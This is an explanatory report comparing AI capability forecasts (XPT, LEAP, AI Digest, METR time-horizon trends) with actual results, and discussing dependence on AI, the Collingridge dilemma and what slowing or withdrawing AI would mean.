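# How fast AI has advanced compared with forecasts, and whether society can still reduce its dependence on it

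## What is being forecast, and what reversing course would mean

Frontier models are the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models at a given time. In 2026 most of them are large systems from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that can write text and software, operate other programs and work through tasks with many steps. Researchers, forecasters and the companies try to predict what the next models will be able to do, and when. Offices, schools and public bodies already use current models, and some people in government and the AI industry now ask whether society could still slow or reverse this adoption.

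### What counts as a forecast

A capability forecast consists of a question about what AI models will be able to do, a date, a probability, and a rule for deciding afterwards what happened. An example is "There is a 70% chance that some model scores at least 90% on a named test before 1 January 2028, according to that test's public results page." A claim such as "AI will transform medicine" has none of these parts.

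Most problems with forecasting questions come from the rule for deciding the outcome. Metaculus, a website that collects and scores the forecasts of thousands of people, compares this rule to a legal contract, because forecasters agree to its terms before they know the result. Its example of a bad question is "When will the United States collapse?" A better one asks for the country's score in a named report in a named year. Metaculus marks a question as ambiguous if the facts are still unclear when the date arrives, and annuls it if an assumption behind it has turned out to be false. Forecasts on these questions are not scored.

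Some forecasts about AI are easier to check than others. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports on a panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are selected for their record of unusually accurate probability forecasts rather than for knowledge of AI. The institute asked the panel about scores on one measure of AI progress, which anyone can look up. It also asked when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive, meaning roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Someone has to judge whether that has happened, and questions that depend on judgement are easy to misreport. After the institute's *Introducing LEAP* presented the panel's early results, a critic writing as titotal described an error in how the institute had framed one such question, and the institute revised its report.

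An event with a 30% chance still happens three times in ten, so a single outcome can't refute a forecast unless the forecaster said 0% or 100%. If one forecaster gives every question a 70% chance, another gives 60%, and 70% is right, it takes about 90 independent questions for the expected gap between them, nine events, to reach two standard deviations. AI questions are rarely independent. One unexpectedly good model can settle a dozen of them in the same direction on the same day, so a year of surprises is weaker evidence about the forecasters than the same number of independent questions would be.

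### Capability, adoption and dependence

Forecasters need something to measure, and three measures come up again and again.

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare models with one another and over time. Once the best models solve nearly all the problems, the benchmark is saturated, and researchers can no longer use it to tell those models apart.

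A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, usually 50% or 80%, measured by how long those tasks take a skilled human. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and put the 50% horizon of OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each AI model a single score, which the research organisation Epoch AI calculates from results on 41 benchmarks. The scale has no natural unit, so Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* sets it by assigning 130 to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to OpenAI's GPT-5 on its medium setting.

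The index uses a technique from educational testing that, as Epoch AI explains, lets examiners compare students who sat different exams. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, puts the ability of models and the difficulty of benchmarks on one numerical scale, so researchers can compare two models released years apart even if the older one's tests have since become too easy to tell newer models apart. But a single score hides how uneven each model's abilities are. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* points out that most people score almost perfectly on abstract visual puzzles and close to chance on specialist science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern, so no single number can rank people and models correctly on both.

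All of these measures concern capability, which here means what a model can do in a test. A model that does well in a test may still be unable to do a job. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, published by METR, the research organisation that maintains the time-horizon figures, explains that the hours describe how long a task takes a person. An eight-hour horizon would therefore not mean that a model can run unattended for eight hours. It would also not mean that AI could do every job. METR's human times come from people new to the project, comparable to a new contractor, and an experienced employee would often be faster. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the answers, whereas most paid work involves other people and cannot be checked automatically.

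Adoption is the use of AI by people or organisations, however hard it would be for them to stop. Dependence is adoption that has become hard to end, and it is measured by what users would lose if the AI went away. An organisation can use AI heavily without depending on it. The staff of a letting agency might all use a chatbot every day to tidy up their emails, but if the subscription lapsed tomorrow they would write the emails themselves, a bit more slowly, as they did two years ago. An insurer that built an older and weaker model into its claims handling, let its assessors go and stopped training new ones can't settle a claim without that model, even though it would score well below the agency's chatbot on a benchmark. A frontier model that its developer has tested but not released may have record scores and no outside users.

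A user that stops using AI loses its benefits, which alone would put the user back where it started. But stopping can also leave the user worse off than before adoption, because the staff have gone or because of skill erosion, the loss of the ability to do a task unaided when AI does it instead. The insurer has this problem, but the letting agency does not. These losses add to the switching cost, which is what a user must pay or forgo to change from one way of working to another. A high enough switching cost produces lock-in, where the user keeps working the same way even after the reason for adopting it has gone.

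Forecasters sometimes mix capability and dependence in one question. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives dates for an "Automated Coder", which it defines as the point where a company building AGI would rather fire all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the project's forecasters, moved his median date for this from late 2029 to mid 2028. The definition captures something a test score would miss, but a better model is only one way to reach the milestone. A company could also get closer to it by reorganising its work around AI until its engineers were of little use without it, even if the model stayed the same.

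Even heavy dependence is also well short of losing control. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a preprint on catastrophic risk, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) reserve the term "permanent human disempowerment" for cases where people have lost any realistic way of restoring their influence. They argue that delegating decisions to AI does not establish this by itself, because people may keep the right to decide, alternatives to switch to and institutions able to revise the arrangement. The insurer is dependent in the sense that hiring and training assessors again would be slow and expensive, but it could still do so.

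### Four meanings of reversing course

Someone who wants society to "reverse course" on AI may want any of the following:

1. Slowing frontier development. Companies go on building more capable models, at a lower rate than they could manage.
2. Pausing frontier development. Companies stop building more capable models for a time, until a set date or until they meet some condition.
3. Restricting new uses. A law or an organisation's own policy keeps AI out of settings where it does not yet work, such as marking school exams or deciding asylum claims.
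4. Withdrawing systems already in use. An organisation removes the AI, and people or other tools take the work back.

A slowdown and a pause both affect models that nobody uses yet, so they leave existing dependence in place. The insurer's old model would keep running, and the assessors would still be gone. Dependence could even deepen during a pause, because organisations would keep finding uses for the models they already have. *‘I told you so’ will be too late when it comes to AI*, a September 2026 column in The Irish Times, argued that slowing innovation would be difficult, practically and politically, but still the right decision. If the industry followed that advice in full, every office that could not work without AI would still be unable to the next day.

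Withdrawal reduces the use of AI but does not directly slow its development. If a hospital removes an AI triage tool and goes back to having nurses do triage, the next model a company trains will be no different. Withdrawal could slow development indirectly if it spread so widely that AI companies lost much of their revenue, and with it the money for training, but a single hospital or ministry would have far too little effect on revenue to do this. Restrictions on new uses also leave frontier development alone, but they can prevent dependence from forming in new places without taking anything away from current users.

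So evidence about one of these measures may not apply to another. A finding that hospitals can drop an AI tool without harming patients is relevant to withdrawal but has little bearing on whether a pause would work. The measures also hurt different people. A slowdown hurts AI companies and deprives future users of something they have never had, whereas withdrawal takes a working tool from people who have arranged their days around it.

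### The Collingridge dilemma

The difficulty of timing any such decision is known as the Collingridge dilemma. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge observed that a technology is easy to change while its effects are unknown and hard to change once they are known. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, by Genus and Stirling, quotes him as saying that by the time the harmful consequences are apparent, control "has become costly and slow".

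*Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that an early technology is still changing, and that its effects become visible only when people deploy it at scale and adjust their behaviour around it. That adjustment also creates firms, workers and customers with an interest in keeping the technology. Waiting to learn more about its effects therefore increases resistance to reversing course.

Collingridge did not think the dilemma was hopeless. He recommended choices that keep the "control cost" low, meaning the cost of applying a remedy when a decision turns out to be mistaken. According to Genus and Stirling, these include keeping several technical options open, preferring low fixed costs when nobody knows the control cost in advance, and building many small units instead of a few large ones. His warning signs were long lead times, large units, heavy capital needs and reliance on specialised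 infrastructure, and he found them in cases including high-rise system building and the US space shuttle. An organisation that hands a task to AI can keep its control cost low by keeping a few people in practice at that task.

He also described a trap involving forecasts, the "hedging circle". Energy planners overestimated future demand, just in case, and built supply to match. Consumers adjusted to the plentiful supply and demand rose, which seemed to vindicate the planners. Such a forecast can come true partly because people acted on it, so its success is weak evidence that the growth was inevitable.

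The dilemma is overstated if taken literally. *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out that rich democracies have brought many technologies under reasonable control after adopting them. They put millions of polluting cars on the road and later cut their emissions, and civil aviation became extremely safe. Control came more easily where regulators already understood how the harm arose, as with exhaust fumes, or where a small number of competent operators could build in precautions. It was harder where the harm depended on how people and institutions responded to the technology, and where the technology was a diffuse and loosely defined capability. General-purpose AI looks much more like the hard cases. The record on cars and aircraft also shows only that regulators can make an entrenched technology safer, not that society can give it up.

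Collingridge's argument is harder to apply to AI because AI has no single early stage. Developers release new models every few months, and a use that is settled in one trade may be unknown in another. Genus and Stirling report a related criticism, that the split between an early and a late stage is too simple and that much can be decided between the two. For AI, it is probably better to ask how late it is for each use separately, since it may be late in programming but still early in the courts.

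### Why pace matters for reversibility

AI policy has a version of this problem. The law firm Wiggin, summarising the International AI Safety Report, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI advances rapidly while evidence about its risks and possible remedies emerges slowly, so policymakers must either act on limited evidence or wait and leave people exposed.

The faster AI progresses, the less time there is between those options. For example, a health ministry might need three years to write and enforce rules for AI in emergency departments. If forecasters expect a good enough model in 2031, the ministry could start in 2028 and expect to finish just in time. But if the forecast is wrong and the model arrives in 2028, hospitals could reorganise around it within two years. The rules would then come into force a year after the old way of working had disappeared.

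Sienicki and Sienicki write the general relation as a gap, G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t), where C_AI is what AI systems can do of consequence at time t and C_control is society's combined capacity to understand, monitor and interrupt them. The gap widens if C_AI grows faster than C_control. They concede that neither quantity has an agreed measure, so the formula is only a way of organising questions. A widening gap may also be harmless for a while if existing safeguards have spare capacity.

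The argument is weak in its step from capability to dependence. If the hospitals in the example had taken ten years to reorganise, the model's early arrival would not have left the ministry with less time to decide. Slow progress does not guarantee safety either, since the insurer came to depend on a mediocre model. Early capability shortens the time to decide only where people adopt the model quickly and then let the alternatives go. However, a better model directly increases what its users lose by stopping, even if they have kept all their old skills.

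Society's decisions about AI also affect whether the forecasts come true. An opinion article, Daily Maverick's *AI is advancing faster than our plans to manage its consequences* (2026), criticizes institutions for planning as if they had decades. It cites a November 2026 update in which the AI Futures Project expected AI to outperform leading human AI researchers during 2027, unless there is a deliberate slowdown. If governments or companies did slow development and 2027 ended without such a system, the forecast would be neither right nor wrong. Metaculus annuls a conditional question if its condition is never met, and forecasters get no score.

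## Expert surveys and forecasting tournaments checked against results

Few detailed forecasts about AI are old enough to check against results. The largest early set comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. It ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when most people had never used a language model.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

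The tournament had 169 participants, about half of them superforecasters and the rest experts on subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages, with rewards for accurate forecasts and for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first forecast alone and then joined online groups made up of either superforecasters or experts. The organisers later merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and the merged groups debated again and submitted new forecasts. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

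The outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions are now known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes four AI results as surprises. Three are benchmark scores: MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice exams from high school to postgraduate level) and QuALITY (questions about long reading passages). The fourth is gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025.

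| Result reached | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups gave each of these results less than even odds. No single row is strong evidence against the forecasts, but by the experts' own probabilities, about one of the four results should have come true, and all four did.

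The superforecasters' initial forecasts were even lower. In July 2022 a model called Minerva raised the best score on MATH from 7% to 50%. Jacob Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reports that superforecasters in the tournament's first stage gave a score above 55% in 2024 only a 5% chance. Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, thinks they had not anticipated Minerva. He acknowledges that some may have run out of time, and that the experts may have done better only because they had already heard about Minerva.

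### How far the results favour the experts

One way to compare two forecasters is to multiply together the probabilities each gave to what actually happened. On the three benchmarks, the experts get

0.214 × 0.25 × 0.435 ≈ 0.0233

and the superforecasters get

0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 ≈ 0.00135.

The ratio is about 17. If the three questions were independent, someone who trusted both groups equally beforehand should now give odds of about 17 to 1 that the experts are the better guide to AI benchmarks. Adding the Olympiad question would raise the odds to about 65 to 1.

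The questions are not independent, though, because all three benchmarks test language models. A superforecaster who in 2022 saw a 7% chance of a general improvement in these models, and expected all three results to follow if it came, would have put the chance of all three at about 7%. That is roughly fifty times the figure from multiplying the three probabilities. If the benchmarks amount to one question, the odds in favour of the experts are only between 2 and 3.5 to 1, depending on which benchmark is used. The right odds are somewhere between that range and 17 to 1, probably nearer the low end.

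Multiplying the probabilities also fails to penalize forecasters for overestimating progress. A benchmark score can land anywhere from 0 to 100%, so the probabilities in the table are presumably the chance of a score at least as high as the one reached. Someone certain of perfect scores on everything would have given each result 100% and beaten both groups. So the comparison shows that the experts were right to expect more progress than the other group did, but not that they had a good idea of where progress would stop.

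The experts also expected more progress in green technology than the superforecasters did, but there, unlike in AI, their optimism made their forecasts less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

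The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Individual participants from both groups easily beat a sample of the educated public, but they did not beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend. Such rules are hard to beat on many of the questions, which concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that barely move. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but none that it beat the trend rule.

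### Other tests of the same forecasters

In 2021 Steinhardt commissioned Hypermind, a forecasting platform, to predict the best scores on four benchmarks at the end of June in each of the next four years. The forecast for MATH in June 2022 was about 13%, and the actual best score was about 50%.

Steinhardt then registered his own forecasts for June 2023. The MATH score was 69.6%, a little below his median, and the MMLU score was somewhat above his median for that benchmark. The Metaculus crowd did slightly better than he did. Hypermind's forecasters were close on MATH, but the MMLU score fell far outside their range. Their MMLU median was 72.5%, which Steinhardt had warned at the time looked too low because combining two existing models would already give about 74%.

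In his final ranking, Steinhardt placed Metaculus and himself roughly level at the top, followed by the XPT's AI experts, the XPT's superforecasters and then Hypermind. The XPT placements were provisional, because the tournament had asked about 2024 and 2030, and in 2023 he could only check its forecasts against newer ones from Metaculus. Hypermind's poor showing may be partly due to its software. A participant in both contests commented under Steinhardt's post that an earlier version had limited how wide a range people could enter, and that the page displayed current scores, which would tend to anchor uninformed forecasters too low.

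Comparisons of forecasts with results depend heavily on when the forecasts were made. Barnett's *AI performance on MATH dataset before 2025* (2021), a Metaculus question, closed with the crowd at 95% and the true score at 94.8%, but the crowd could revise its forecast until closing day, when little was left to predict.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, calls for frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, with separate accuracy records for machine-learning researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets. It notes that in Steinhardt's experiment the researchers' forecasts had improved by the second year, while the superforecasters' forecasts were still too low.

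### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's current panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which is due to run for three years, goes some way towards this. Its white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), describes monthly questions about AI's capabilities, adoption and effects. Most of the questions concern dates still in the future, but a few already have informative results.

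In late 2025 the panel forecast the best accuracy any model would reach on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then scored 33%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress.

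This is probably right, but the evidence is limited. GPT-5.2 got its score on problems from the third quarter of 2025, and the set changes over time, so scores on newer problems may be lower, though the institute will still count the 33%. A reader also pointed out that there were only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five, and earlier models had together already solved three. A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve five or more out of 15 about one time in twenty, and because the question takes the best score from any model, many models have a chance to get a lucky score. So 14% was very likely too low, but 15 problems are too few to show by how much.

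In the survey of April and May 2026, respondents forecast the longest 80% time horizon, a measure published by METR, that any model would achieve by the end of 2026. The best so far was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This exceeded the public's median forecast and was 18 minutes short of the experts', with more than seven months left in the year. Since the record can only rise, all three medians will probably turn out too low. Even so, all three groups expected the record at least to double, and this miss is much smaller than the one on MATH in 2022.

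The panel's longer-range answers are harder to reconcile with these. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours between late April and the end of December means doubling about every seven months, which would bring the 80% horizon to eight hours in the autumn of 2027. But the median expert expected eight hours in 2030, and the public expected it in 2037. Only the superforecasters, at 2028, came close. The experts may expect progress to slow sharply after 2026, or they may have answered the two questions without comparing them.

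LEAP has also asked when AI will beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench, the institute's own test of forecasting accuracy. In results the institute published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected this by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the public by 2033. By July the institute had published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Parity would still fall short of beating the superforecasters, so the question remains open, but the later dates look doubtful.

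Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes what the milestone would mean. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* notes that the human score comes from a single exercise in 2024, and that the AI models now answer different questions, many about weather, sport and financial data. Some of the superforecasters who gave an early date also thought an AI win would show little about real forecasting ability. *Not So Fast*, the company's reply to the parity claim, argues that the statistical adjustment linking the old human score to the new questions grows less reliable every month.

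Metaculus runs a contest in which people and bots compete at the same time. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, far too little to rule out chance. The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. The bots' recent gains are therefore not just a product of comparing them with an old human score. However, four of the ten professionals still finished ahead of every individual bot.

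LEAP's panellists have revised their forecasts of AI's impact as results came in. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, they rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale that puts credit cards at level 7 and electricity at level 8. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters moved about twice as far, ending close to where the experts had begun. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* and *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* describe later surveys on catastrophes, the first government restriction on a model's release, life expectancy and wealth.

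### Forecasts that were about right, or too high

Forecasters do not always underestimate AI, as the AI Digest survey for 2025 shows. The survey had 421 respondents, who answered between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025 (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*). Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their forecasts with the results. Respondents could also give a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer, and the last column shows how often those ranges contained it.

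| Question for the end of 2025 | Value given at the start | Median forecast | Result | Ranges containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
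| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 57.7% |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% | 73.0% |

The benchmark forecasts were good overall. The main exception was Cybench, a hacking test, and Epoch AI suggests that some respondents expected companies to hide high scores on it. The median forecast for SWE-bench Verified was too high. The near-perfect median for FrontierMath was partly luck. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open and claimed a score of about 24%, up from 2%. Forecasts made before the announcement were about 30% too low and those made after it were about 10% too high, which put the overall median almost exactly on the result.

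The revenue forecasts were the least accurate, and they were too low. The survey's starting figure was out of date because OpenAI's part of it came from August 2024, and the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple, and even tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion. Revenue actually grew about 4.8-fold. By contrast, respondents overestimated the rise in public concern. They expected the share of Americans who named technology as the country's top problem to rise several-fold, but it barely changed.

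The AI Digest found most of its respondents through X and its newsletter, so they were not a representative sample. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. This group expected very fast progress, and benchmark results roughly matched its forecasts. Superforecasters in 2022 expected much less progress and were badly wrong, so whether AI has beaten the forecasts depends heavily on who made them.

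Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the survey, overestimated scores on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she calls her revenue forecast of about $17 billion a complete failure. For the end of 2026, she predicts a 50% time horizon of 24 hours, a score of 169 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and combined revenue of $110 billion. The index forecast is close to the existing trend, since the best score was 154 when she wrote and had been rising by 15.5 points a year.

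The Metaculus crowd has also moved its date for "weakly general AI" later. The question is still open, so the earlier forecast cannot yet be scored as an error.

### Dates for human-level AI

Forecasts of human-level AI attract the most attention and are the hardest to check. AI Impacts, a research group, surveys researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. In its 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), respondents as a group gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. Asked instead about machines that could take over every occupation, they gave a 50% chance by 2116. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The gap of almost seventy years suggests that many respondents did not have a settled view.

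An earlier survey in the series, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), discusses whether such forecasts can be trusted. It notes that political experts have predicted less accurately than crude extrapolation, but argues that progress in many technologies has been surprisingly regular, so AI researchers could use the trends in their forecasts. It adds that combining many people's forecasts usually works better than relying on one person's. However, combining forecasts does not remove a bias that everyone shares, and the XPT's results on AI benchmarks seem to show such a bias.

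LEAP's median forecasts for AGI are 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, but summaries often omit the conditions attached. The system must be commercially available and outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. Running it must cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour. More than half of LEAP's panellists must also agree that such a system exists.

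The dates are conditional as well. The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel would agree on AGI before 2100, and 2050 is the median only if that happens. Multiplying through gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The date by which an expert with these views should think AGI more likely than not is therefore in the late 2050s. (This is approximate, because the medians for the two parts may come from different people.)

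### Wording and the choice of questions

LEAP's first survey described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and asked experts what percentage of panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%. The Forecasting Research Institute first presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, but the form of the question doesn't support that reading. Someone who is 51% sure that 30% of the panel will choose a scenario and someone who is 99% sure of it would both answer 30%. titotal described this error, and in the institute's corrected wording, the average expert expected 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario.

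A second complaint was that even the slow scenario was far too ambitious for the bottom of a scale. It had AI handling about half of all freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots making coffee in some homes. A member of the institute's team replied that respondents only had to choose the best match, so anyone who expected less could still choose "slow". This is a fair defence of the question, but it means that a vote for "slow" does not show that the voter expected AI to reach the level described.

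Small changes in how a question is worded can affect estimates even more when the event is very unlikely. In a 2023 study by the institute, respondents asked for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage gave a median answer of 5%. The median was 1 in 15 million when the question asked for odds in the form "1 in X" and listed examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning.

Benchmark questions avoid most of these problems, but they have a selection problem. People write questions about benchmarks that researchers care about and that models have not yet mastered, and developers work directly on the same benchmarks. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic often puts SWE-bench Verified first when it announces a model, and that some people's job is to raise the score. A benchmark that nobody tries to improve on rarely becomes a forecasting question, so a record of underestimated benchmarks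 may overstate how far forecasters underestimate AI in general. Forecasters also underestimated revenue, though, and a company can't raise its revenue by training a model on the test.

### Whether short-run accuracy says anything about the long run

The people who forecast benchmarks best do not so far agree about the distant future, though their agreement would be very useful evidence. In the XPT, the correlations between short-run accuracy and beliefs about existential risk were all close to zero. This is weak evidence in either direction, because the participants differed little in accuracy and many of the 38 questions had nothing to do with AI.

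The AI Digest survey gave a similar result. Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted benchmark scores about as accurately as those who expected it later. The later group did slightly better, but not significantly. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* notes that the forecasters' median date was 2030 and their benchmark predictions were about right, so a naive reading would put AI on track for human-level ability in 2030. It also reports that people with later dates did just as well, and the same naive reading of their predictions would put AI on track for those later dates.

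People can agree about next year's benchmark scores and still disagree about what they mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who expects AGI to take several decades. They disagree largely about how closely benchmarks track progress towards human-level AI, so another year of results will do little to settle the matter.

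The next large group of XPT questions resolves in 2030 and will test the forecasts over eight years instead of two or three. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. In 2022 the experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%.

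## Trend lines and scenario models checked against results

In the 2022 tournament, even the median forecast showed no sign of beating a rule that extended the current trend. The best-known trend in AI is METR's series of time horizons. Researchers have also built larger models that use such trends to predict when human-level AI will arrive, and some are now old enough to check against results.

### How METR measures a time horizon

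METR uses about 230 tasks. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest take more than 20 hours. The measurement has four steps:

1. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks against the clock. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the length is two hours. If nobody has completed a task, a researcher estimates its length.
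2. An AI model attempts each task several times, typically eight. Each attempt counts as a pass or a fail, and reviewers check suspicious passes for cheating.
3. METR fits a curve that gives the model's chance of success at any task length.
4. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the 50% horizon, and the length at which it crosses 80% is the 80% horizon.

In a post on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) gives the curve as

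p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

where t is the length of a task and p is the model's chance of completing it. METR picks the values of h and β that best fit the model's results. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Setting p to 0.8 and rearranging gives

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β).

For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon h is about 12 hours and the 80% horizon is a little over one hour, which implies a β of about 0.6. The curve therefore gives a failure rate of about one in five even on tasks a tenth as long as h.

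Models perform less consistently than Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* suggests when it loosely describes a model's time horizon as the longest task it can complete. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's original tasks. According to METR, on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

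### From GPT-4 to Claude Mythos Preview

METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026 and measured 14 models again. METR (2026) gives these 50% horizons, among others, in its announcement of the new suite:

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 min | 1.6 to 6.9 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 h 0 min | 32 min to 1 h 46 min |
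| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h 0 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |

Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026 with a time horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which had an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. The same day, METR posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

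The doubling time depends heavily on where the trend line starts, and also on which tasks are in the suite:

| Period | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, enlarged suite |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 197 days |
| From 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

A horizon that doubles every 197 days grows 3.6-fold in a year, while one that doubles every 89 days grows 17-fold. The figures from 2024 are the least certain because they rest on the fewest models and have no intervals. The figure from 2019 in the last column uses old measurements for the earliest models because METR did not test those models on the new tasks.

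By the summer of 2025 the acceleration was visible but looked modest. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) estimated that the horizon's doubling time was about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. He had seen reasonable arguments for much faster progress, under which the horizon might have reached eight hours by that August, but concluded that this hadn't happened. Claude Opus 4.6 passed eight hours less than six months later.

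### One extrapolation, worked through

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR's original paper, reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Seven months is about 213 days. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out on 24 February 2025 with a horizon of 60 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6 came out 346 days later, on 5 February 2026. Extending the trend from the first to the second gives

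60 minutes × 2^(346/213) ≈ 185 minutes,

or about 3 hours 5 minutes. METR measured almost four times that. The horizon had doubled every 97 days between the two models, and at the paper's rate it would not have reached 12 hours until late March 2027.

The paper had warned the trend might have accelerated since 2024. A doubling time of 131 days would have given a prediction of 6 hours 15 minutes, and one of 89 days a prediction of 15 hours. But METR calculated those rates in January 2026, when most of the year in question was over, so neither prediction counts as a successful forecast.

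Several things could make the gap look bigger than it is. The first is uncertainty in the starting value. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet's true horizon was 1 hour 46 minutes, the top of its range, the prediction rises to 5 hours 27 minutes, still less than half the measured value.

The second is a mistake that METR corrected on 3 March 2026. Its fitting procedure had included a penalty on β that made every curve too shallow. Removing it cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, and those of earlier models by less. The value for Opus 4.6 includes this correction, but the 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet comes from the January table and does not. The mismatch hardly matters, because moving the starting value by 20% in either direction would give a prediction between 2 hours 28 minutes and 3 hours 42 minutes.

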